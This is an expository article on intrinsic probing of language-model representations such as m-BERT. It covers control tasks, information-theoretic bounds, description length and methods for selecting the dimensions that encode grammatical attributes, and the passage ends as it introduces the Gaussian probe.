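# Intrinsic probing: finding which dimensions of a representation encode a linguistic property

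## Probes and the problem of their capacity

Probing tests what a language model's internal vectors encode about the text the model processes. Most of the work described here uses multilingual BERT (m-BERT), which turns each word of a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. That list is the word's representation, and each number is one dimension, which many papers call a neuron. The representation depends on the whole sentence as well as the word, so "bank" has different representations in "the bank of the river" and "the bank raised its rates". Training sets the numbers, and nobody decides in advance what any of them should stand for, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether they encode grammatical tense, for instance.

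To probe m-BERT for tense, a researcher runs "The child slept" through the model, keeps the vector for "slept" and labels it "past". She does the same for thousands of other verbs, taking their tenses from a corpus annotated by linguists. Tense is the attribute here, meaning a grammatical property with a fixed set of values. She then trains a classifier, called the probe, to predict the value from the vector, without changing m-BERT's own weights. Finally, she tests the probe on verbs from sentences that were not used in training. If it predicts the right tense 95% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time, the vectors contain information about tense.

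Extrinsic probing tests whether a probe can predict the property from the whole representation. Intrinsic probing also tries to identify which of the 768 dimensions encode it. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes the aims of intrinsic probing as a proper superset of the extrinsic ones, and defines the task as finding the subset of *k* dimensions that is most informative about the property. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) points out that trying every subset is infeasible (768 dimensions have about 10<sup>231</sup> subsets). Searching for a good subset without trying them all, which *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) named dimension selection, requires elaborate methods. Every version of that search judges a set of dimensions by how well some probe performs on it, so interpreting the results depends on what a probe's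 success means. Researchers have disagreed about that since 2019.

### Measuring a probe in bits

Accuracy is a crude score because it counts a confident correct answer and a lucky one the same. Much of the dispute therefore uses the information-theoretic formulation that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) gave in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*.

Let $T$ be the attribute and $R$ the representation. The entropy of the attribute is the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks at the vector:

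$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

If half the verbs in the corpus are past and half present, this comes to 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If nine in ten are past, it is only 0.47 bits, because "past" is already a good guess. Write $H(T \mid R)$ for the uncertainty that remains, on average, to someone who knows the representation. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how many bits of uncertainty the representation removes:

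$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The trouble is that $H(T \mid R)$ depends on the true probability of each tense given each vector, $p(t \mid r)$, which nobody knows. A probe supplies a substitute, its own predicted probability $q(t \mid r)$, and the natural score for it is the cross-entropy: the average, over held-out examples, of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct value. For any example, $-\log_2 p = -\log_2 q - \log_2 (p/q)$. Averaging both sides gives

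$$H(T \mid R) = H_q(T \mid R) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is never negative. The probe's cross-entropy $H_q$ is therefore never smaller than the true remaining uncertainty, and subtracting it from the entropy gives a figure that the mutual information must equal or exceed:

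$$I(T;R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Suppose the two tenses are equally common, so the entropy is 1 bit, and a probe that predicts the tense of verbs such as "slept" has a held-out cross-entropy of 0.4 bits (it gives the right tense a probability of about 0.76, taking a geometric average). Then the representation holds at least 0.6 bits of information about tense. If the true remaining uncertainty were 0.25 bits, the mutual information would be 0.75 bits, which is 0.15 more than this lower bound. A better probe, with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, would raise the bound to 0.7. A probe that often gave high probability to the wrong tense might have a cross-entropy of 1.3 bits. The bound would then be −0.3 bits, which is correct but uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

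The cross-entropy has to be measured on held-out examples. A large probe can memorise every label in its training data and bring the cross-entropy there to zero, which would wrongly imply a full bit of information even if the vectors were pure noise. Because any test set is finite, the bound holds only up to sampling error.

### Control tasks

The capacity problem is that a probe's high accuracy may come from what the probe learns instead of what the representation encodes. The tense probe's 95% accuracy could have either source. The past-tense verbs may lie together in one region of m-BERT's vector space, in which case the probe detects a distinction that m-BERT encodes. Or the vector for "slept" may do little more than identify the word, and the probe may have memorized the label "past" for that word during training. Holding out sentences doesn't prevent this, because a new test sentence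 can contain a word from the training set.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a model with two context-sensitive layers on top of a layer of fixed word vectors. They compared it with a copy whose weights above the word vectors were random. A probe for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) scored 97.8% on the first layer of the real model and 95.7% on the first layer of the random one. On its own, the 95.7% would have suggested that the random layers captured grammar well.

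Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task keeps the words, the vectors and the set of possible labels, but assigns the labels at random. Each word type (a distinct word in the vocabulary, as opposed to one of its occurrences) gets one label, drawn with the same frequencies as the real part-of-speech tags. Every occurrence of the word in the training and test data carries that label, whatever the context, so "slept" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels follow no rule, a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. It can only guess the labels of words absent from the training set, which limits its score.

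Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The figures below are for the first layer of ELMo on English newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. The probes' hidden layers have 1,000 units unless the row gives another number.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
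| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The accuracies on the real task are nearly identical, but the control accuracies differ by almost thirty points. A multilayer probe of the usual size learns a random assignment of labels to words nearly as well as it learns parts of speech. On the harder task of finding each word's grammatical head, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Dropout, which researchers commonly used to regularize probes, did not reliably improve selectivity, and it lowered the two-layer probe's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.2 to 3.4. Very small hidden layers, weight decay and less training data did help, though only at particular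 settings. Even the linear probe, which many had treated as too simple to learn anything by itself, got 71.2% of the random labels right.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached its high score by memorising, but not that it did. Since the linear probe reaches 97.2% with much less capacity to memorise, most of the multilayer probe's 97.3% probably doesn't depend on memorising either. Still, given the control result, the multilayer probe's accuracy alone doesn't justify any inference about ELMo.

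Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer has higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

### The case for the strongest probe

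Pimentel and colleagues thought the worry about probe capacity was misconceived. If probing means estimating mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound and the highest bound is the closest to the true value, so researchers should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. Overfitting raises a probe's cross-entropy on held-out data, so it cannot inflate the estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the property, because a probe can only predict the property from information in the vector.

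Pimentel and colleagues also proved that, under a mild assumption, m-BERT's vectors for a sentence such as "The child slept" hold exactly as much information about tense as the sentence itself. They cannot hold more, because they are a function of the sentence, and processing can lose information but never create it (the data-processing inequality). To show that they cannot hold less, the proof assumes that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, which is plausible because the vectors range over a continuum and there are only countably many sentences. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, and since recovering it is also a kind of processing, the sentence cannot hold more information than the vectors. Because we know this before running any experiment, even a perfect probe would tell us only about the language, not about the model.

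Their objections to control tasks are more specific. A control task gives each word type one fixed label, which removes ambiguity. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. This makes the control an easier and stranger problem than the one it is supposed to match, and its ideal solver is a lookup table with no learned parameters. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning the words of a language is largely a matter of memorising them.

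They instead propose a control on the representation. They keep the true labels, replace the contextual vector with one that depends only on the word type, and measure how many extra bits of information the contextual vector provides. The entropy of English part-of-speech labels is 3.61 bits. Their probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with m-BERT's vectors and 0.39 with those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Context therefore added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. On this task, m-BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. On dependency labels, such as subject and object, it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%.

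Some of the differences were negative. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with m-BERT and 0.23 with fastText. By Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, this is impossible for the true quantities, since the word type is recoverable from the contextual vector. They attribute it to the difficulty of learning from limited data, surely correctly. But then the estimates partly measure how easily a probe can extract the information, which is what advocates of simple probes cared about. The theorem also applies to an untrained network whose vectors are all distinct, and no one would conclude that such a network has learned tense. The information-theoretic argument is sound, but few people who build probes were asking the question it answers. Pimentel and colleagues more or less concede this when they recommend that the field develop a rigorous notion of ease of extraction, which they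 do not attempt themselves.

Whether a control randomises labels or vectors may matter less than the debate suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues, with a derivation and experiments, that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is random. It recommends choosing probes with a control rather than by raw cross-entropy.

### Putting a price on complexity

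Two proposals from 2020 tried to keep strong probes and make them pay for their strength.

Voita and Titov recast probing as a problem of sending a message. Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had a good probe, she would need to send only the corrections to its predictions, which take as many bits as the probe's cross-entropy summed over the data. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to describe it count too, and the total is the description length. A memorising probe may predict very well and still give a large description length, because its weights store the whole mapping from words to labels.

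They computed the total in two ways. The variational code counts the bits needed for the weights directly. It treats each weight as uncertain, and the number of bits grows with the distance between the weights' distribution after training and a prior that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to encode the next block of labels, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the data run out. If the probe can learn the property from few examples, the labels start to take fewer bits early on.

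For the first layer of ELMo, the two-hidden-layer probe had a test accuracy of 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task, which uses random tags. The variational code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits, and the online ones were 96 and 515. The accuracies therefore differed by less than six points, while the code lengths differed more than fivefold. On the layer of fixed word vectors, accuracy was lower for real tags (93.7%) than for random ones (96.3%), but the random ones still took more kilobits to encode (267 against 163). Voita and Titov repeated that comparison with ten sizes of probe. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but their description length was never shorter. The variational method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. On the first layer, the pruned probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for real tags, against 272 and 260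 for random ones.

This seems to be the most satisfactory answer to the capacity problem as Hewitt and Liang posed it, because researchers no longer have to search for a probe of the right size. However, a probe's description length still depends on a convention, which is the prior in the variational code and the learning algorithm that Alice and Bob share in the online code.

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) make that objection to priors and at first keep accuracy and complexity as separate numbers. They train many probes per representation, fifty for each measure of complexity, and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and the line through such probes is the representation's frontier. One measure of complexity is the nuclear norm of a linear probe's weight matrix (the sum of its singular values,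 roughly its size). Another is how well the probe can fit its training data when the labels are shuffled. This resembles a control task, but it shuffles labels by occurrence rather than by word type and scores the probe on the training set.

Their plots show why simplicity alone is no better a criterion than accuracy alone. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation for parts of speech is a one-hot code, a vector that only identifies the word, because a simple probe can't use much beyond the word's identity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the one-hot and fastText vectors beat m-BERT on parts of speech at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. A dictionary lookup from the training set scored 86% in English and between 72% and 87% across the five languages in the study.

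They attribute this to the task. Most words have one usual part of speech, so labelling them gives a contextual model hardly any chance to show an advantage. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must recover the grammatical tree of the sentence, the area under the frontier in English was 0.57 for m-BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. (Marathi was an exception, with m-BERT at 0.25 and fastText at 0.27.) "Slept" has the same problem as a test, since the form of the word settles its tense. "Put" would be a fairer test, because "they put it away" could be past or present, and a reader can tell which only from the surrounding text.

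### Control accuracy is not all the probe's doing

Selectivity rests on the assumption that a representation cannot encode the random labels of a control task, so any accuracy a probe achieves on them must come from the probe itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* and found it false.

They freeze GPT-2 and, instead of adding a separate classifier, train a prefix of vectors that goes before each question and steers the model towards answering with a label. This prompting probe scored 94.28% on parts of speech and 74.48% on a control task built in the manner of Hewitt and Liang. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 19.80, compared with 24.43 for a multilayer probe and 40.81 for a linear one (logistic regression). By this measure, the prompting probe learned the most by itself of the three.

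They then repeated the experiments on a GPT-2 with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have stayed about the same. Control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for the prompting probe, roughly what one gets by always answering with the most common label. It fell from 69.58% to 45.71% for the multilayer probe and from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear one.

The prompting figure is the most dramatic but probably the least informative. The prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so scrambling them damages the probe as well as what it is probing, and Li and colleagues admit that they cannot fully explain the collapse. However, the multilayer probe sits outside the model, and its score also fell, by 24 points. All the probes trained for a single pass over the data, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. Pretraining probably makes words easier to tell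 apart, which helps a probe memorise labels for them. Hewitt and Liang had already made this point about the two layers of ELMo. Control accuracy then depends on both the probe's capacity and how clearly the representation identifies each word, so subtracting it penalises representations that identify words clearly.

The two standard baselines can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same probe. The prompting probe is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best by accuracy on a random model, where lower is better. It scored 13.14% there on real parts of speech, while the multilayer probe scored 47.89%.

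Researchers still use control tasks, mostly as a routine check. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, report 96% accuracy on parts of speech and 63% on the control task, and note that a selectivity of 33 is in line with probes that others have accepted. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, use selectivity instead of accuracy as their main score. They built a control task for a part-of-speech dataset in African languages and probed seven models in six of those languages, using a probe with a hidden layer of 50 units. Selectivity was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo, and it was low in the early layers and highest in the later ones. They take this to show that performance reflects what the models have learned rather than what the probe has memorized. The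 result of Li and colleagues makes the differences between layers harder to interpret. Early layers probably identify the word more plainly, which would raise control accuracy and lower selectivity even if all layers encoded parts of speech equally well.

Aduah and Meyer also found a limit of control tasks, which assign a random label to each word type. News topics belong to whole articles, and the names of people and places often span several words, so for both they used models with random weights instead.

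Control tasks are still recommended for probing studies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put control-task baselines first in their list of reporting standards for these studies, followed by using the least expressive probe that will do. They also recommend comparing results with those from random representations and using description length to weigh accuracy against complexity. Running both the control task and the random-representation baseline is sensible because the three probes tested by Li and colleagues ranked in nearly opposite orders under the two.

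## Searching for the dimensions that encode a property

The search for informative dimensions can use the same score as the information-theoretic work on whole vectors: the probability that a probe gives to the right answers on held-out words. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Choose a set $C$ of at most $k$ dimensions, cut every vector down to those dimensions, and train a probe on what is left. The best set is the one whose probe has the highest log-likelihood:

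$$C^\star = \operatorname*{argmax}_{C \subseteq \{1,\dots,768\},\; |C| \leq k} \;\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_C\big(t^{(n)} \mid r_C^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $r_C^{(n)}$ is the shortened vector for the $n$-th held-out word, $t^{(n)}$ is the correct value of the attribute, and $p_C$ is the probe for the set $C$. The set with the highest log-likelihood has the lowest cross-entropy, so it gives the highest lower bound on mutual information.

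*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, by Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, uses the same objective with exactly $k$ dimensions instead of at most $k$. This makes no difference for the true information, because adding a dimension cannot reduce it. It can matter for a probe trained on limited data, whose predictions may get worse with an extra dimension to fit.

Finding the best set of dimensions exactly would mean comparing every set. Even with a limit on size, there are soon too many sets to compare, since m-BERT has 294,528 pairs of dimensions, 75 million triples and about 10<sup>79</sup> sets of 50. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast method that always gives the best set.

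*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used an algorithm that can prove that a set of $k$ neurons is the best possible for a linear probe, but it is practical only for small $k$. The paper first discarded all but the neurons with the largest differences between class means, so the set is proven best only among the neurons that remained.

Gurnee and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that single dimensions are the right units to search over. They probed the inner neurons of a model's feed-forward layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful. They see no reason, apart from quirks of optimisation, why a property should line up with single dimensions of the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Most intrinsic probing uses m-BERT vectors of this second kind. If m-BERT encoded tense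 along a diagonal direction through all 768 dimensions, the search would need many dimensions to recover it, even though the encoding would be simple.

### Greedy selection

Greedy selection builds a set one dimension at a time instead of searching over whole sets. A researcher trains a probe on each of the 768 dimensions alone and keeps the dimension with the best held-out score. She then tries that dimension with each of the other 767, keeps the best pair, and continues in the same way.

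The first step is guaranteed to find the best single dimension because it tries them all, but later steps have no such guarantee. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of neurons in models of tabular data, uses this single-neuron search as a baseline and notes that it is equivalent to running an optimal solver for one neuron and takes less computation.

To see what can go wrong, suppose three dimensions carry information about whether a verb is past or present, and the two tenses are equally common.

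- Dimension 1 averages 0.5 for past verbs and −0.5 for present ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each tense.
- Dimension 2 averages 1 and −1, but it also responds to something irrelevant, say the length of the sentence, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.
- Dimension 3 measures only that irrelevant quantity, with a small error of its own (standard deviation 0.5).

If all the noise is normally distributed, the best possible probe for each set has the following accuracy. Ranking the sets by log-likelihood would give the same order.

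| Dimensions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84 |
| 2 | 69 |
| 3 | 50 |
| 1 and 2 | 87 |
| 1 and 3 | 84 |
| 2 and 3 | 98 |

Greedy selection takes dimension 1 first and then dimension 2, which gives 87%. The best pair is 2 and 3, because subtracting dimension 3 from dimension 2 removes most of the noise. Greedy selection can't find that pair because it never drops a dimension it has already taken.

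Greedy selection also ranks the dimensions by the order in which it picks them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, define an optimal ranking as one whose first $k$ entries are the best set of size $k$, for every $k$. No such ranking exists in the example above, because the best single dimension is dimension 1 and the best pair does not include it.

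The greater difficulty in practice is the cost. If every candidate set needs a new probe, the first dimension takes 768 probes, the second 767 and the fiftieth 719:

$$768 + 767 + \dots + 719 = 50 \times \frac{768 + 719}{2} = 37{,}175$$

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give the rounder figure of 38,400 probes, which is 768 times 50. Stańczak and colleagues give 37,893, which is the total for 51 dimensions. Both figures are for one attribute in one language. Stańczak and colleagues studied 29 combinations of language and attribute, which would have required more than a million probes.

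As a baseline, they retrained a probe for every set of dimensions under consideration, but for only six of the combinations. For English number, this took several hours on one graphics card, while the methods that avoid retraining took minutes or seconds. Those methods use a single probe that can score any subset of dimensions. The Gaussian probe was the first probe of this kind.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues keep adding dimensions until they have selected 50, even when the log-likelihood falls. They do this to keep dimensions that help the probe classify more words correctly but also make it confidently wrong about a few others, which lowers the likelihood. Such dimensions may be informative despite some noise or outliers.

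### From treebanks to test scores

Most of this work takes its sentences from Universal Dependencies (UD), a collection of treebanks (corpora with grammatical annotations for every word). Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used about 420,000 sentences in 36 languages.

They then translate the UD annotations into the labels of UniMorph, a scheme for describing word forms in any language, using rules from *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (2018). According to a preliminary survey in *UniMorph 2.0* (2018), about 68% of UD features have a direct equivalent in UniMorph, and these cover 97% of complete UD tags. The two schemes sometimes describe a language differently. For example, UD includes Italian imperatives, but UniMorph's Italian tables have none, so the converter leaves those labels incomplete. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also correct apparent typos in the converted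 labels and drop any that list alternatives.

The next step is to run each sentence through m-BERT. The model splits some words into fragments and computes a separate vector for each fragment, so researchers usually average these to get one vector per word. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues take the vectors from the last layer, while Antverg and Belinkov use layers 2, 7 and 12. The dataset includes only words that have the attribute being probed. For example, a dataset for tense leaves out infinitives because they have no tense.

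Researchers also exclude rare values. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues drop any value with fewer than 100 different word types in the training, validation or test data. This eliminates definiteness in Portuguese, which only the articles mark, and the future tense in Spanish, which is rare in the treebank. Antverg and Belinkov, who apply the same filter, found that it makes memorising less effective for a probe because it removes mostly function words. Stańczak and colleagues require only 20 occurrences. With the 100-type threshold, the results apply mainly to common values that many different words can take.

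Each treebank has three parts, each used for a different purpose. The counts below are for English tense in Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' data.

| Part | Present | Past | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,129 | 9,359 | Fitting the probe |
| Validation | 1,063 | 996 | Choosing the dimensions |
| Test | 940 | 981 | Reporting the result |

Choosing dimensions and scoring them require different data. Picking the best of 768 candidates favours dimensions that happened to do well on the words used to choose them, so a score on the same words would be too high. For probes that need many passes over the training data, Stańczak and colleagues hold out a tenth of that data to decide when to stop training, so that they use the validation data only to choose dimensions.

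### Two rankings without a search

Before Torroba Hennigen and colleagues proposed their objective, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, had ranked dimensions with a single linear probe. They trained it on all dimensions at once and took the size of each weight as a measure of importance. The probe minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_i \mid r_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

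where $\theta$ contains one weight for each combination of a dimension and a value, such as dimension 212 and "past". The first term is the usual classification loss. The second penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero, and the third penalises the sum of their squares, which spreads weight over groups of correlated dimensions. The combination is called the elastic net.

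Dalvi and colleagues use the weights to rank the dimensions. For each value of the property, they sort the dimensions by absolute weight and keep the top few that together make up a small percentage of that value's total weight. They pool these dimensions across values, then raise the percentage step by step, adding new dimensions to the ranking as they appear.

Antverg and Belinkov noticed that this gives every value an equal share of the top places. If ten dimensions matter for one value and two for another, the first ten places include three unimportant dimensions for the second value, ahead of five important ones for the first. They use a simpler score, the mean absolute weight over the set of values $Z$:

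$$s_j = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} |\theta_{j,z}|$$

The ranking also depends on the penalties. Dalvi and colleagues chose theirs by hand, setting both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 10<sup>−5</sup>, which lowered accuracy on English parts of speech only from 94.0% to 93.4%. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found choosing by hand cumbersome and error-prone, and automated it. For each pair of penalties they compute

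$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

where $A_t$ is the probe's accuracy when it sees only the top 20% of dimensions and $A_b$ its accuracy on the bottom 20%. $A_z$ and $A_l$ are the accuracies on all dimensions without and with the penalties. A good setting separates the top of the ranking from the bottom and costs little accuracy. (Durrani and colleagues later cite the gap between top and bottom as evidence that the rankings work, but the choice of penalties already favours such a gap.) To find how many dimensions a task needs, they retrain the probe on the top of the ranking, adding 1% of the dimensions at a time, until its accuracy is within half a point of the full probe's. That takes a hundred retrainings at most.

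The second ranking needs no probe at all, and Antverg and Belinkov call it Probeless. Let $q_j(z)$ be the mean of dimension $j$ over all training words with value $z$. The score adds up the differences between the means for every pair of values:

$$r_j = \sum_{z, z' \in Z} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

When the property has two values, this is twice the distance between the two means, because the sum counts the pair in both orders. The only computation is averaging and sorting.

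With plenty of data and penalties too light to matter, the linear probe's weights on the three made-up dimensions would be 2, 4.25 and −4 for "past", and the same with opposite signs for "present".

| Dimension | Mean, past | Mean, present | Mean absolute weight | Probeless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The weights rank the dimensions 2, 3, 1. Probeless ranks them 2, 1, 3, and greedy selection ranks them 1, 2, 3. The rankings differ because the methods measure different things. A weight reflects what a dimension contributes alongside all the others, so dimension 3 scores highly for cancelling noise even though it carries no information about tense by itself. Probeless scores each dimension alone and ignores how much it varies within a tense, so it ranks dimension 2 above dimension 1, even though dimension 1 is the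 better predictor. Greedy selection scores each dimension together with those it has already selected.

Ranking by weight worked best here, since its top two dimensions are the best pair, but a small change to the representation can spoil the ranking. Suppose we add a fourth dimension that is an exact copy of dimension 2. The squared penalty is smallest when the two copies share the weight equally, so each gets 2.125 and both rank below dimension 3. Dimension 3 now ranks first, although on its own it predicts tense no better than chance. With only the absolute penalty, the penalty is the same however the weight is divided between the copies, so one copy might keep all the weight and the other rank last, although the two are identical.

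Because of problems like this, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues argued that selection by performance should be more robust than selection by weight. They expected weights to be sensitive to correlated dimensions, regularisation and variance. Variance matters because a dimension's weight depends on the scale of its values. If every value of dimension 1 were a tenth as large, the dimension would carry the same information about tense, but its weight would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect, which would move it from last place to first. Its Probeless score would fall to a tenth of what it was.

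Correlated dimensions affect Probeless differently. The two copies of dimension 2 would get the same high score and rank first and second, although the second copy adds nothing to the first. Because Probeless sums over pairs of values, it also favours dimensions that split the values evenly when an attribute has many of them. Finnish case, for example, has ten values in Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' data. A dimension that separates one case from the other nine gets credit for 9 pairs, while one that separates five cases from the other five by the same distance gets credit for 25. Probeless would therefore rank a specialised dimension low, even if it identified its one case perfectly.

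Researchers still use both approaches. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares methods closely related to the two. The weight-based method did better for very small sets of neurons, and the mean-difference method generally did better somewhere between five and ten neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) scores each method's rankings by how much they agree with those of other methods, and Probeless was the most consistent.

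### Scoring a set of dimensions

Mutual information in bits is hard to compare across attributes, because some attributes have more uncertainty to remove. English tense has an entropy of 1 bit in the test data above and Finnish case about 2.7, so half a bit of information is half of what there is to know about the first and less than a fifth for the second. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides by the entropy:

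$$\mathrm{NMI}(C) = \frac{H(T) - H_q(T \mid R_C)}{H(T)}$$

The numerator is the lower bound from the probe's cross-entropy, using only the dimensions in $C$. An NMI of 1 means the probe always predicts the correct value with full confidence. A probe that ignores the vector and assigns each value a probability equal to its overall frequency has a cross-entropy equal to the attribute's entropy, so its NMI is 0.

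Accuracy has no such fixed zero, so it has to be compared with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always answering with the most common value. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe got slightly over 65% on Latin, averaged over attributes, for both m-BERT and fastText. In the Latin test data, always answering "indicative" gets verb mood right 84% of the time, and always answering "singular" gets number right 74% of the time. For case, which has five values, the best constant answer is right only 37% of the time. The baseline averages 65% over the seven Latin attributes, the same as the probe, and the probe's normalised score was about zero.

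m-BERT may still encode something about Latin grammar, because the score is a lower bound and the Latin treebank has little training data. For grammatical number, it has about 5,000 training words, compared with 639,000 for Czech. But the near-zero score does show that the 65% accuracy is not evidence that m-BERT encodes these attributes, which we couldn't tell from the accuracy alone.

Accuracy can also be high when NMI is low. For example, a probe might give the correct tense a probability of 0.99 for nine verbs in ten, but only 0.0001 for the tenth. Its accuracy is 90%, but its loss on the tenth verb is 13.3 bits, which raises the average loss to 1.34 bits per verb. If the entropy is 1 bit, the NMI is −0.34. A low or negative NMI can therefore mean that a probe is overconfident, even when the dimensions are informative.

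This is a problem when plotting how information accumulates as dimensions are added. The true mutual information can never fall when the set grows, but the estimate can, because the probe overfits or because its assumptions suit the new dimension badly. In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' curves for grammatical case in five languages, NMI rises at first and then declines. They deal with this by giving each set the best score that any of its subsets achieved:

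$$\mathrm{LBNMI}(C) = \max_{C' \subseteq C} \mathrm{NMI}(C')$$

LBNMI is lower-bound normalised mutual information; LBMI is the version in bits, and LBA is the version for accuracy. In practice, there are too many subsets of $C$ to try them all, so the maximum covers only those that greedy selection produced on the way to $C$. If the probe scored 0.40 on the first 20 dimensions and 0.31 on the first 30, the LBNMI for 30 dimensions is 0.40. This is valid because a set holds at least as much information as any of its subsets.

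Taking the maximum biases the result upwards, though, because each score comes from a finite sample and the highest is likely to be one that is too high by chance. For a rough estimate of the bias, suppose the loss per word has a standard deviation of 1 bit. With the 1,921 English test verbs, the standard error of the average is 0.023 bits, and the largest of 50 independent errors of that size would be about 0.05 bits on average. For Lithuanian gender, with 455 test words, it would be about 0.1 bits.

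The real bias should be much smaller. All the sets are scored on the same words and each contains the one before it, so their errors mostly rise and fall together. Early sets with clearly lower scores also have no chance of being the maximum. For attributes that the probe predicts well, the bound's slack is probably larger than the bias. The bias matters more when there is little information to find, because a few lucky scores can lift the maximum above zero.

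Taking the maximum can also overstate the performance of an unstable probe, because its scores vary more, and it hides the point at which adding dimensions starts to make the probe worse. Stańczak and colleagues report plain NMI, which shows that decline. Another way to avoid the bias would be to choose the best subset on the validation data and report only its score on the test data.

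## The Gaussian probe

Greedy selection has to score about 37,000 sets of dimensions for each attribute in each language. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues made this practical with a decomposable probe, which needs training only once, on all 768 dimensions, and can then be evaluated on any subset. The probe is decomposable because it uses a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which extends the bell curve to many dimensions.

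Most probes learn to tell the values of an attribute apart directly. The Gaussian probe instead models how the vectors for each value are distributed, and infers the value from that. For English tense, it has one Gaussian for past-tense verbs and another for present-tense verbs:

$$p(r \mid t) = \mathcal{N}(r \mid \mu_t, \Sigma_t) = |2\pi\Sigma_t|^{-\frac{1}{2}} \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(r-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (r-\mu_t)\Big)$$

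Here $\mu_t$ is the mean vector for the value $t$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ is a 768-by-768 table with the variance of each dimension on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of dimensions elsewhere. A vector gets a low density if it lies far from the mean in a direction where vectors with that value vary little.

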